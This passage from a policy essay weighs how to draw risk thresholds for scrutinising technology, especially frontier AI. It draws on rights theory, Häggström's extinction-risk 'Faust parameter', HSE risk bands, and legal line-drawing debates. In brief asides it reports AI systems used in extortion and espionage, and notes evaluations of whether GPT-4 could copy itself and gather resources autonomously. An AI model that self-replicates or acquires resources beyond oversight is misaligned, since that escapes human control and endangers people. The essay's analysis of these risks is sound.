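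A threshold also goes wrong when a risk is spread over many people. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, describes a man who wants to get rid of a toxic chemical cheaply. In Smith's version of the case, dumping it in a pond gives one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, while pouring it into a river gives each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those figures, only dumping it in the pond violates a right. Yet pouring it into the river would harm one person on average, a thousand times the expected number for the pond. If the risks are independent, the chance of harming at least one person downstream is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63% (Smith gives 64%).

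McCarthy adapted the case from McKerlie's *Rights and Risk* (1986). McKerlie thinks that Nozick's own argument can be answered, but that theories of rights cannot handle risk satisfactorily because of their basic nature.

Compensation, the other reply in Holm's survey, has different weaknesses. Nozick notes that paying everyone exposed to a risk would mean calculating and making an enormous number of tiny payments. Paying only those who are harmed is much easier, but it does little for those who die. He suggests that people could sell the right to any payout in advance and so benefit while alive. Even this would not work for human extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or collect.

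Nozick also considers a proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each gains the freedom to pursue risky activities. This exchange is roughly fair for driving, although a child who dies on the road never gets to drive. It is much less fair for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies can impose that risk. The benefits of the technology would have to compensate everyone else.

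### A sliding scale in place of a threshold

McCarthy accepts that we have a right against every risk, however small, but denies that rights are absolute. If you are away and I need some of your medicine to save my life, I may take it, though I owe you compensation. I may not take it for a little pleasure, or if you need it to save your own life. So whether I may infringe your right depends on how much good doing so would do and how heavily it would burden you.

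He measures the burden of a risk by expected harm. A 10% chance of a ten-unit harm burdens someone as much as a 1% chance of a hundred-unit harm, or a certain harm of one unit. The smaller the burden, the less good it takes to justify it. The pleasure of a country drive justifies a tiny risk to people who live by the road. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a badly injured person to hospital. In normal circumstances, no amount of good would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without consent.

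On this view we do not need to decide which risks count as high, and McCarthy doubts that we would even want to draw that line. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* proposes something similar for property rights. The worry is that strong protection against trivial infringements would make it wrong to light a fire without the agreement of everyone the smoke might reach, so the paper gives different infringements different levels of protection.

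Smith objects that McCarthy's view makes rights too weak, because even the wish for a piece of toast can be enough to override a neighbour's right. McCarthy replies that we probably take small risks to large numbers of people too lightly, and that his view might correct this.

Low-odds Russian roulette makes it harder to say which risks others can object to. Going for a Sunday drive and firing a gun with a million chambers at someone may impose the same one-in-a-million risk of death and give the same pleasure, but most people would permit only the drive. McCarthy suggests that the difference lies in intention, because the gunman means to impose a risk and the driver merely foresees one. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who is offered toast if he will play low-odds roulette on his neighbour. This man intends only to get the toast, but his act is hardly better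 than the original gunman's. Smith argues that Holm's similar proposal, which appeals to the agent's reasons, fails in the same way.

The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, doubts that theories of this kind offer a real alternative to weighing costs and benefits. She argues that they mostly explain who should pay after an accident, and that when they are used to decide which risks are permissible, they rely on some version of the same weighing. McCarthy's scale fits her description fairly well, though he requires the good to outweigh the burden by a wide margin. Fried also counts driving at 50 miles an hour and driving at 65 as different acts. Releasing a frontier model with a particular safeguard and releasing it without that safeguard are also different acts, so a person can object to one without objecting to the other.

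If McCarthy is right, people have some claim against every risk that others impose on them, but a good enough reason outweighs it. The weather app's makers can give such a reason in a sentence. A company that might kill many people would need a far better reason, and outsiders would need to know much more about the project to judge that reason. His view therefore fits with scrutiny that increases with risk, although, as he admits, deciding what "sufficiently outweighs" a claim takes a lot of judgement.

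### Whether the harm would need explaining

Smith's own solution keeps a threshold but applies it to a different measure of risk. If the man with 100,000 revolvers shot his neighbour dead, nobody would ask how it could happen, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and that one was as normal a place as any other. If a neighbour died because someone made toast, we would want to know what had gone wrong. Perhaps the wiring was faulty, something flammable was near the toaster, and the owner had left the house.

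Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs a special explanation beyond the act itself. He imagines ranking all the ways things could go by how abnormal they are, with the most normal at zero. The abnormality of a harm is the gap in rank between the most normal situations in which someone performs the act and the most normal ones in which the act also causes the harm. The gap is zero for Russian roulette, however many revolvers there are, and large for toast. On this account, we have a right that others not act in ways that could harm us without anything sufficiently abnormal happening.

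This is the kind of theory Nozick hoped for, because it ranks acts differently than probability does. It also handles many cases in which a risk is spread over many people. If it would be normal for the chemical in the river to harm somebody, there must be at least one person whom the chemical would be normal to harm, and that person has a complaint.

Smith doesn't say how abnormal a harm must be before the right lapses, and notes that if the threshold is too high, the paralysis problem returns. He tentatively suggests that rights should depend on normality because a person is less responsible for a harm that also needed faulty wiring or a gas leak. He also accepts that if fences and trespass laws kept people away from the river, each injury would need an explanation, so polluting the water might violate nobody's rights even with a 63% chance that it harmed someone. He says anyone who finds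 this unacceptable should look for a reason to object other than individual rights.

Nuclear power suggests that public scrutiny needs another reason. A meltdown at a well-built reactor would need a lot of explaining, but few people would conclude that the reactor's neighbours have no claim to inspect it. Smith allows that we might have a second right, against high probabilities of harm, but that right would justify scrutiny only if harm were highly probable.

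Smith's test is appealing for AI because it doesn't require an exact probability. But people would disagree about how to apply it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, everyone's death would be the normal result of building superhuman AI with current methods, and survival would need explaining. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would take a long series of blunders would call it abnormal. The two sides would have to settle how such systems are likely to behave before they could use the test.

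Some libertarians reject any right against mere risk. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes the economist Murray Rothbard, who warned that once people may use force against risky activities, "the sky is the limit". Warren wants to replace probability thresholds with the everyday idea of an aggressive action. By this standard, an armed robber who tries to enter a house has begun an attack, while known robbers who meet for pizza have only made an attack more likely.

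Rothbard's warning is a causal slippery slope argument, so it needs evidence about how governments behave. Warren's distinction is clear enough in cases of robbery, but he concedes that it would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. Training an AI model that its makers fear is much more like a dangerous experiment than a robbery.

### The Faust parameter

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks how much risk would be acceptable in releasing a single AI model, using OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-5 as his example. He begins with a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. If the chance were 10^-30, Häggström would not object, because crossing a street is far more dangerous.

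He thinks even crossing a street has more than a 10^-30 chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. If GPT-5 had a 10^-30 chance of ending civilisation, that would hardly be worth worrying about.

Next he considers a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8 × 10^9 × 10^-6 = 8,000, which he considers a great many for a single product, but he does not say that such a risk is always wrong. The calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, much like Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. Decision theorists disagree about whether to trust such calculations.

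The answer also depends on whether we count future people. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. If we include them, a one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of ten billion lives. With Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume that humanity spreads through space or that minds can run on computers, even a 10^-30 risk can mean an expected loss of trillions. We therefore can't dismiss a 10^-30 risk on the basis of expected deaths alone. Häggström ignores it because ordinary activities, such as crossing a street, would otherwise be impossible.

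According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept to continue developing AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, which amounts to 160 million expected deaths among people alive today. He defends this figure by arguing that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them.

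That defence depends on how much AI would reduce other dangers. Suppose humanity faces a 10% chance of extinction without advanced AI, and AI would cut this to 8% if it did not kill us itself. If only survival matters, AI is worth building only if its own risk of causing extinction is below about 2.2%. If it would cut the other risks only to 9.9%, the limit falls to about 0.1%. A Faust parameter is therefore partly a judgement about benefits, and people should revise theirs when they learn more about those benefits. The taxi passenger who refuses a 1% risk to save five minutes might accept it to get a dying child to hospital.

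Häggström says only that the threshold is far above 10^-30 and far below the present level of risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. Those two limits are about 29 orders of magnitude apart. He is right that if the lower risk is acceptable and the higher one is not, the risk must become unacceptable somewhere between them. But this is the line-drawing form of the sorites argument from the previous section, and it doesn't show where that happens.

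If Häggström is right that the risk is above 10%, it exceeds even Aaronson's 2% limit, so the two don't need to agree on an exact limit. Häggström doesn't say whether a one-in-a-million risk from a new model would give others a claim to object. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about how large the risk is, which his argument for drawing a line can't settle. He also warns against applying the 2% limit separately to every new model, since the risks accumulate.

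### Severity, reversibility, numbers and evidence

The literatures on rights and on extinction both suggest that probability alone is a poor way to rank decisions, and at least four other features matter.

The most obvious factor besides probability is the severity of the harm. An automated fitness coach that causes a muscle strain in one customer in a hundred is more likely to hurt any given person than a driverless car is to kill one, but death is so much worse that the car may still deserve closer scrutiny.

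How far people can undo the harm also matters. A social network can restore its old ranking formula next week, and a company can pay for a broken arm, but no one can restore or compensate a person who has died. People can also learn from a mistake they can reverse, so they can sometimes allow a product and correct it later. If a model could kill everyone, any examination has to happen beforehand.

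The number of people exposed matters too, as the river case shows, and so does whether they would all be harmed together. The million residents of a town might each run a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, or they might share a one-in-a-million chance of all dying at once. Each person's risk is the same either way, and the expected number of deaths is one. If the risks are separate, there is a 63% chance that somebody dies, but the town survives. If the risk is shared, almost certainly nobody dies, but the worst outcome is the end of the town. People who care about the survival of communities, or of humanity, have a reason to treat the shared risk as more serious.

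The quality of the evidence also matters. Suppose a company's engineers calculate a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. If there is a 1% chance that their reasoning contains a serious mistake, and the true risk in that case is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in 91,000. That is eleven times their figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong. When the claimed risk is very small and the possible harm very large, outsiders can do a lot of good by checking the argument.

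Häggström compares OpenAI's release of GPT-4 to the first nuclear test in 1945. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found it very unlikely, but they ended their report by recommending further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The test went ahead, and we now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model could probably not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but it released the model even though it said that fully understanding these risks would take more research.

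These features let us rank some decisions against each other, though they don't add up to a single score. Outsiders have a stronger claim to examine one decision than another if it is worse on some features and no better on the rest. The catastrophic model is worse than the weather app on every feature. The driverless car and the ranking formula are harder to compare, because the car does more serious harm to fewer people.

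### Numerical limits in engineering

Safety regulators have had to choose figures even though philosophers disagree. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplaces and many industrial hazards, set out three bands of risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It considers a yearly risk of death below about one in a million broadly acceptable and does not usually ask for further precautions. It considers a yearly risk above one in 1,000 unacceptable for workers in all but exceptional cases. The upper limit is one in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk for the good of society.

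Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. This means the operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The middle band works rather like McCarthy's sliding scale, with a fixed limit at each end. HSE based the limits partly on the risks people already ran in daily life and in hazardous industries.

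Limits on the risk to each person can miss accidents that kill many people at once, so HSE added a separate guideline. For a major industrial site, HSE suggested that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people was intolerable if its estimated chance was above one in 5,000 a year.

### Carrying numerical limits over to AI

The two kinds of limit give very different answers when we apply them to a threat to everyone. Häggström's example is a one-in-a-million chance that a new model kills all eight billion people. If this were the only such risk in a year, each person's risk would be at the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable band, despite the 8,000 expected deaths. If we instead extend the guideline for 50 deaths, reducing the permitted probability in proportion as the number of deaths grows, the limit for eight billion deaths is about one in 800 billion a year. HSE never meant its guideline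 for this purpose, and the calculation mainly shows how much the answer depends on which limit we extend.

Nobody knows the probabilities, which is a bigger obstacle. Engineers can often use records of many similar valves to estimate how frequently one fails. No such records exist for human extinction caused by AI, and Häggström says that there are no reliable estimates of that risk for the release of new models. Developers also could not show by testing that a risk is anywhere near as low as one in 800 billion.

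Researchers have made more progress with harms that people can count. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no authoritative and generally accepted set of risk thresholds for frontier AI. They say many existing thresholds rely only on tests of what a model can do and are weakly linked to evidence of actual harm. They want quantitative thresholds that account for uncertainty, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one.

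The proposed tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain factor and each link shows that one factor depends on another. Each node has a set of probabilities that depend on the states of the nodes linked to it. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money, the network might cover how convincing AI makes the messages, how well it picks targets and how many attacks defenders' AI tools block. Analysts estimate each factor from tests and crime data, combine the estimates into an overall risk and revise it as new evidence arrives.

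The method is promising for phishing because there are many attacks to learn from, but estimates of cyber risk can go out of date quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort money from 17 organisations in a month, while still directing much of the work. By November 2025, Anthropic was reporting an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations by itself. For a loss of human control over AI, analysts would have to estimate several of the most important probabilities by judgement. A network would at least let readers see where those guesses are and how much the result depends on them.

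Häggström thinks that AI developers should have to show convincingly, before they release a model, that the risk is small. He doesn't say how small, but under such a rule a company that could not estimate the risk would have to hold the model back.

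## Whether a line drawn on a spectrum is arbitrary

A regulator who asks companies to prove that a risk is small has to pick a figure, and a critic can ask why the figure isn't slightly higher or lower. For example, nobody could show that a yearly risk of death of one in 900,000 differs in any way that matters from the Health and Safety Executive's figure of one in a million. In criminal law, much more can depend on such a small difference. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) gives the example of Arkansas, where selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence. A dealer 1,001 feet away avoids the extra ten years, although he is hardly less to blame than a dealer two feet closer.

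### The argument from unequal treatment

The argument against such lines has three premises and a conclusion:

- An authority may treat two cases very differently only if a relevant difference between them is large enough to justify it.
- On a continuum, the cases just above and just below any line hardly differ.
- An authority that enforces a line treats those cases very differently.
- Therefore an authority that enforces any line on a continuum treats some cases unjustifiably.

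This is a better argument than the continuum fallacy, because someone who makes it can reject the tolerance premise. So pointing out how much the two ends differ doesn't answer it.

The same complaint comes up when a computer program makes the decision. A lender's program might accept one applicant and refuse another who earns a dollar less. Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer (2022) think designers should remove such jumps in outcome when they come from inaccuracy in the program. When a jump seems to predict something real, they find the ethics less clear, because accuracy, equity and proportionality can support different answers. They want designers to detect and examine these jumps, but not necessarily to remove them. That seems right for laws as well. A jump needs a reason, but the reason need not be a large difference between the people on either side of it.

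### Having a line, placing it and fixing the exact point

A legislature that draws a line on a spectrum decides to have a line, chooses a region for it, and fixes an exact point. It can have good reasons for the first two choices but no reason to prefer the exact point to nearby ones.

The argument relies on the principle that treatment should match relevant differences, and that principle supports having a line. Without one, the authority must either treat every case alike or judge each case separately. Treating every case alike would avoid separating nearly identical cases, but it would also give the weather app and the catastrophic model the same scrutiny despite the enormous difference between them.

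Judging each case separately doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that courts often cannot decide a case under a vague law just by applying what the law requires, so they cannot always decide like cases alike. Two judges who ask whether a risk is "unreasonable" may reach opposite answers about nearly identical projects without either misreading the law. Endicott thinks judges have an independent duty to resolve disputes that the law leaves open, and he does not conclude that the rule of law is unattainable. A legislature that fixes an exact point settles such disputes in much the same way, but in advance and for everyone.

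A line's purpose determines roughly where it belongs. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines 100 women standing in order of height and asks where the tall ones begin. Nobody can answer sensibly without knowing what the line is for. If "tall" means able to reach the top shelf of a particular closet, the answer is easy to find, but if it means tall enough for professional basketball, the line goes somewhere else. Kolber complains that jurors have to choose between manslaughter and murder for a reckless driver without this kind of information, because courts ordinarily don't tell them what sentence each verdict carries.

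A line for decisions that could kill thousands of people therefore belongs higher on the ladder of technology decisions than a line for protecting children from bad advice, which should cover the talking doll. *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026) gives another reason to draw a line in one region rather than another. It argues that scale is behind most technology regulation, and that doing more of something can create new kinds of harm as well as more of the old kind. For example, one shop's security camera records who came in, while a million linked cameras could record everywhere a person goes. A legislature worried about tracking has a reason to put its line somewhere between one camera and a million, even though no single camera makes the difference.

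Within the right region, a legislature can pick the exact point for a line without having a reason to prefer it to nearby points. Similarly, a shopper has a reason to buy a loaf of bread but no reason to choose between two identical loaves, and nobody thinks this makes buying bread irrational. The comparison is imperfect because the choice of loaf gives no one a complaint, whereas a company just above a line pays for a review that its rival just below avoids. But if the legislature moved the line to exempt that company, the next one up would have the same complaint. The company is really objecting to lines in general, so whatever justifies having a line also answers its complaint.

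People also call a decision arbitrary when an official acts on a whim or a grudge. A published line that applies to everyone guards against this, even if nobody can explain why it is at that exact point. It is more worrying when somebody did choose the exact point for a reason. If a legislature set a limit just above the risk of one company's product because the company had lobbied for it, the limit would be corrupt, though not arbitrary in either sense.

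### An invented example of what a misplaced line costs

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a $10 million outside review of a project reduces the project's chance of causing it by a tenth. If that chance is p without a review, the review saves 0.1 × p × $1 trillion on average, which is $100 billion × p. This equals the cost of the review when p is 1 in 10,000, so a review saves more than it costs only when p is higher than that.

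Suppose 100 projects have chances of catastrophe spread evenly from 0 to 1 in 1,000. About 10 are below the break-even point and 90 are above it. The table compares several policies with a line at exactly 1 in 10,000.

| Policy | Projects handled wrongly | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Line 20% too high | 2 go without a worthwhile review | $2 million |
| Line twice as high as it should be | 10 go without a worthwhile review | $50 million |
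| Review every project | 10 get a review that isn't worth its cost | $50 million |
| Review no projects | 90 go without a worthwhile review | About $4 billion |

A line that is 20% too high does little harm because it affects only projects for which a review is barely worthwhile. Reviewing each of the two projects it misses would have cost $10 million and saved $11 million on average. More generally, if the line is off by a probability d, about 100,000 × d projects get the wrong treatment, and the average loss on each is half of $100 billion × d. The total loss is $5 × 10^15 × d^2, so doubling the error makes the loss four times as large. Legislators therefore need to get the order of magnitude right, but they don't need to worry about an error of 20%.

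On these figures, reviewing everything is a far smaller mistake than reviewing nothing. That changes if we add a million harmless projects, such as new colours for weather apps. Reviewing them all would cost another $10 trillion, ten times the cost of the catastrophe, and would prevent no harm. A line at 1 in 10,000 excludes them all, and so does a line 20% above it. Most real decisions about technology are much more like these harmless projects than like the original hundred.

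The right region depends on figures that people dispute. If the catastrophe would cost a thousand times as much, reviews would be worth their cost for projects with risks above 1 in 10 million. If a review removed only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even point would rise to 1 in 1,000, and none of the 100 projects would be worth reviewing. The example also assumes the regulator knows each project's risk. If it thought every risk was a tenth of its true size, a line at 1 in 10,000 would lead to no reviews, and the loss would be the full $4 billion. Such a regulator would gain far more from improving its estimates than from refining the line.

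The calculation shows that a slightly misplaced line wastes little money, but the line is still unfair to the company that pays $10 million when its rival pays nothing. The legislature could reduce that unfairness by paying for reviews out of taxes.

### Why people hold to an arbitrary point

A regulator has reason to enforce the exact line even though small errors cost little, because each exemption makes the next harder to refuse. Suppose a company asks for an exemption for a project with a risk of 1.05 in 10,000. Granting it costs only about $500,000 on average. The next company, at 1.1 in 10,000, then points out that its project is hardly any riskier. If the regulator keeps granting exemptions, it eventually reviews nothing and the losses reach $4 billion.

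An arbitrary point can help stop this slide. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people who cannot communicate often settle on the same option because it stands out, as when two people who have lost each other in a city both go to its main station. Such an option is called a focal point, or Schelling point. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* applies the idea to lines that people need to hold against gradual pressure.

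Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might reasonably take five pills, give the money to charity and stop at 95% of his original peacefulness. But after five pills he cares slightly less about peace, so he is willing to take five more. Each later version of him reasons the same way, until he is a murderer. Although 95% is not inherently a better stopping point than 94%, Gandhi does better if he commits to it before the first pill, for instance by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth.

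Some limits are easier to keep to than others. Alexander describes playing a computer game late at night, when ten more minutes always seems harmless. He can commit to stopping at midnight because it is a round number, and he thinks 12:10 would be much harder to stick to. Similarly, a legislature with no basis for choosing between limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 9,700 should choose the round figure, because people will remember it and notice if someone changes it.

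Groups can also use a focal point to protect one another. Alexander's example is a country where 49% of people are atheists who hate religion, and each of 51 small religions has 1%. If the other religions stand by while the government bans three of them, the atheists outnumber the remaining believers by 49 to 48 and can ban the rest. The religions would be safer if they all defended every religion, including those they dislike.

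These are causal slippery slopes, which Alexander thinks occur when a policy changes people's willingness or ability to oppose later policies. An exemption for a technology company could do this if the company spent some of its profits lobbying for the next exemption. Eugene Volokh, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes another mechanism, in which people may pay little attention to each small change, so the law can move a long way without anyone being persuaded that it should. A fixed, well-known figure makes the changes easier to see.

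Committing to a line does harm if the line is in the wrong region. In the invented example, a legislature that set its line at 1 in 1,000 and defended it on principle would lose $4 billion. Alexander also notes that some exceptions have been stable, such as the bans on Holocaust denial that parts of Europe have had for years, and he suggests that such exceptions can become new focal points. A legislature could therefore allow for mistakes by announcing when it will reconsider the line and what evidence would lead it to change the figure. It would then make the change openly and for everyone, rather than grant one exemption after another.

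### Rules and standards

Legislators can draw a line without giving a number. A rule fixes the line in advance, while a standard leaves it to judgement in each case. Kolber compares a ban on driving above 60 miles an hour with a ban on driving at an unsafe speed. The rule punishes someone who does 65 on an empty road in clear weather and permits someone to do 59 on a crowded, icy one. The standard fits its purpose better, but it is harder to apply and gives police officers more room to be arbitrary or biased.

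In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between a rule and a standard as a choice about when to decide what the law requires. Lawmakers work out the content of a rule before people act, whereas a court works out the content of a standard afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards usually cost more to use, because people have to predict what a court will decide and the court then has to decide it. A rule therefore makes more sense when similar cases come up often. Suppose that a good rule costs $5 million more to write, and that each case under a standard costs an extra $50,000 in lawyers' fees and hearings. The rule becomes cheaper after 100 cases. This reasoning favours a rule for talking dolls, because many companies may sell similar ones, and a standard for the most dangerous AI projects, because they are few and differ a good deal from one another.

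When a standard is applied matters more if the harm is irreversible. A court can decide after a car crash whether the driver was careless, and the prospect of paying damages gives other drivers a reason to take care. But a standard for projects that could kill everyone is useful only if someone applies it before the projects go ahead, as regulators do when they license medicines.

Standards also affect how people think about their own conduct. In *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron discusses laws that use words such as "reasonable" and "excessive". These laws require people to think about their situation, which may show more respect for their intelligence than a precise limit does. A company that must take reasonable care can't stop thinking about safety just because it has met a numerical limit. The drawback, according to Waldron, is that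 people may apply such a law differently from the officials who enforce it. A company could sincerely conclude that its tests were reasonable and still be fined because the regulator disagreed.

A little uncertainty about the line may be useful. When everyone knows exactly what the law requires, many people do just enough to comply. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci argue in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* that uncertainty can benefit society by keeping people from bunching at the legal minimum and giving different people different incentives. For example, a company that doesn't know whether regulators will accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 has a reason to aim for a lower one. But the same uncertainty may deter another company from a harmless project, and it is hard to defend when the penalty is prison.

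A legislature can use a rule to decide which projects need a review and a standard to define what the reviewers should look for. The rule then only has to identify the projects that deserve a closer look, which is easier than determining in advance which ones are safe.

### Graded scrutiny

Kolber's answer to the dealer at 999 feet is to make the jump smaller. In work that began with his 2014 article *Smooth and Bumpy Laws*, he compares laws to light controls. Turning a dimmer a little changes the light a little, but pushing an ordinary switch does nothing until the light suddenly comes on. A law is smooth if a gradual change in conduct brings a gradual change in its legal consequences, and bumpy if such a change sometimes has no effect and sometimes has a dramatic one.

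Rules and standards can both be smooth or bumpy. A flat $100 fine for speeding is bumpy, while a fine of $10 for every mile an hour above the limit is much smoother, even though the limit is just as exact.

Kolber points out that the main theories of punishment imply smoothness. If people deserve punishment in proportion to their blame, slightly more blame should bring slightly more punishment. The same is broadly true if the aim is to deter dangerous people or lock them up. American accident law has moved in this direction. Many states once denied all compensation to victims who were even slightly at fault, but most now reduce it according to their share of the fault. In the smoothest version of this system, a victim who is 10% responsible for a $100,000 injury receives $90,000 instead of nothing.

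Laws with sharp thresholds can also create bad incentives. *Brackets are a bad way to regulate*, a forum post, gives the example of US federal mandatory minimum sentences for cocaine trafficking, which are five years from 500 grams and ten years from five kilograms. A trafficker who already has 500 grams faces the same minimum for any amount below five kilograms, so the minimum doesn't discourage them from adding more up to that point. The post argues for a formula that raises the penalty continuously.

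Under graded scrutiny, low-risk technology projects might face no requirements, somewhat riskier ones might have to publish a short report, the next group might need an outside audit, and the most dangerous might need a licence. This answers much of the argument from unequal treatment, because the difference in treatment at each line is smaller, but it can't answer all of it. The boundaries between levels are still lines, and somebody has to pick the slope of even a smooth formula. For example, nobody can show that a speeding fine should be $10 rather than $11 for each mile an hour over the limit.

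Kolber names four disadvantages of smoothing the law, and each would affect graded scrutiny too. It usually costs less to decide whether someone has crossed a line than to measure how far they went. A regulator running a graded scheme would have to estimate how risky each project was, not just whether it was above the limit.

Some jumps are also unavoidable. Kolber notes that the difference between no nights in prison and one night is much larger than the difference between 999 nights and 1,000. A company's first inspection may likewise require it to hire lawyers and open confidential records, while the second adds much less. He thinks the state should do nothing about very small wrongs, such as a modest betrayal of a friend. The equivalent here is the weather app, which would get no public scrutiny.

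His other two concerns are notice and discretion. With fixed penalties, people may know more clearly what to expect, and biased officials have less discretion. If regulators could choose any level of scrutiny, a large company's lawyers might persuade them to accept a report instead of an audit, which a small company might not be able to do.

These drawbacks sometimes outweigh the benefits. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, Kolber concedes that arrest law needs a distinction police officers can apply easily, and that it is hard to think of a better one than the line between felonies and misdemeanours, although that line tracks the seriousness of crimes only roughly. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, agrees that criminal law is full of drastic jumps, but describes doctrinal and practical obstacles to smoothing them. The case for smoothness is also weaker for scrutiny than for punishment,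 because paying for an unnecessary audit is much less serious than spending ten extra years in prison.

The invented example roughly shows how much grading could add. Suppose regulators can also use a quick check that costs $1 million and removes a twentieth of the risk. The best policy is then to use the quick check for projects with a risk between 1 in 50,000 and about 1 in 5,600, and the full review for riskier ones. This saves $32 million more than the single line at 1 in 10,000, which is worthwhile but less than 1% of the $4 billion that the single line saves compared with no reviews.

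Kolber warns that under a bumpy law, a small mistake in placing a line can massively distort the outcome. The single line in the example is bumpy, since a project gets either a $10 million review or nothing. Yet a 20% mistake in placing it costs only $2 million, because a review is worth about what it costs for any project near the line. A line does the most damage when crossing it has a far greater consequence than cases near it deserve. The Arkansas law draws such a line, because moving two feet doesn't make a dealer ten years more blameworthy, wherever the legislature puts the boundary.

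### Two lines for geoengineering research

A climate policy proposal avoids much of the argument over where exactly to draw a line by drawing two and leaving the cases between them undecided. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate system to counter global warming, for example by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. By 2013, several expert groups had agreed that larger and riskier interventions need more scrutiny, but they had made no progress on deciding where "small" ends and "large" begins.

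*End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Parson and Keith, 2013) describes a debate that was splitting into two camps. Some campaigners and a few scientists wanted strict control of all geoengineering research, or at least of all outdoor experiments, partly because they feared a slide from research to deployment. Other scientists wanted no new controls. Parson and Keith reply to the first camp that an experiment can disturb the environment less than a single aircraft flight or a fish farm does, so regulators would have to single it out by its purpose, which researchers could conceal.

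Parson and Keith thought that reckless projects help people who want a broad ban, and that the threat of a broad ban gives scientists a reason to avoid scrutiny. One such project, funded by a Haida village, spread 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust over 10,000 square kilometres of ocean off British Columbia in 2012. It was meant to feed plankton, restore salmon stocks and earn carbon credits, and the Canadian authorities apparently didn't know about it.

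For methods that block sunlight, the proposed lines are based on radiative forcing, which is how much a project changes the balance between energy reaching the Earth and energy leaving it. Parson and Keith average it over the planet and a year. Scientists and governments would commit to a moratorium above about 10^-2 watts per square metre, a level at which the global climate might barely respond. Below about 10^-6, valuable research could go ahead if scientists announced their plans in a public registry, published their results in full and followed the best environmental rules wherever they worked.

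For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere produces a forcing of nearly 4 watts per square metre. A project that changed the balance by one watt per square metre for a year would have to cover about 510 square kilometres to reach the lower line and about 5.1 million square kilometres, roughly half the area of the United States, to reach the upper line.

The upper line is 10,000 times the lower one. Parson and Keith thought the two ends needed action most urgently, and they expected few experiments in the middle because scientists had little to learn from them at that stage. If they were right, the argument from unequal treatment is much weaker, because hardly anyone would be close enough to either line to complain about a rival just across it. Doubling either figure would also change very little.

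The same approach would be harder to use for AI, because many people want to build and sell products in the middle of that spectrum, such as the social network's ranking formula and the next ordinary frontier model. If governments didn't rule on those cases, the companies would decide for themselves.

Hamilton (2013), in *Geoengineering*, objected that there were no apparent rival camps with well-developed proposals. He thought Parson and Keith had described two extremes and presented their own plan as the middle way. This warning is fair because anyone can make a plan look moderate by choosing what to put on either side of it. Keith also had a stake in the outcome. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) reported that he was developing an outdoor experiment on the stratosphere. He disclosed this in the proposal and said the experiment would go ahead only with public funding and authorisation.

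Governments never declared the moratorium or adopted the two lines. Keith's plans led to Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment. In 2021 the team wanted to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test its equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, objected along with Swedish environmental groups. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay, the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

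A flight that releases nothing is far below any limit on radiative forcing. The opponents objected mainly to what the research might lead to, which a measure of physical disturbance cannot capture. Parson and Keith had meant the moratorium to reassure people about this, but the Harvard team tried to run a small experiment when no government had promised to stop a large one.

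## Whether examining some decisions commits us to examining all of them

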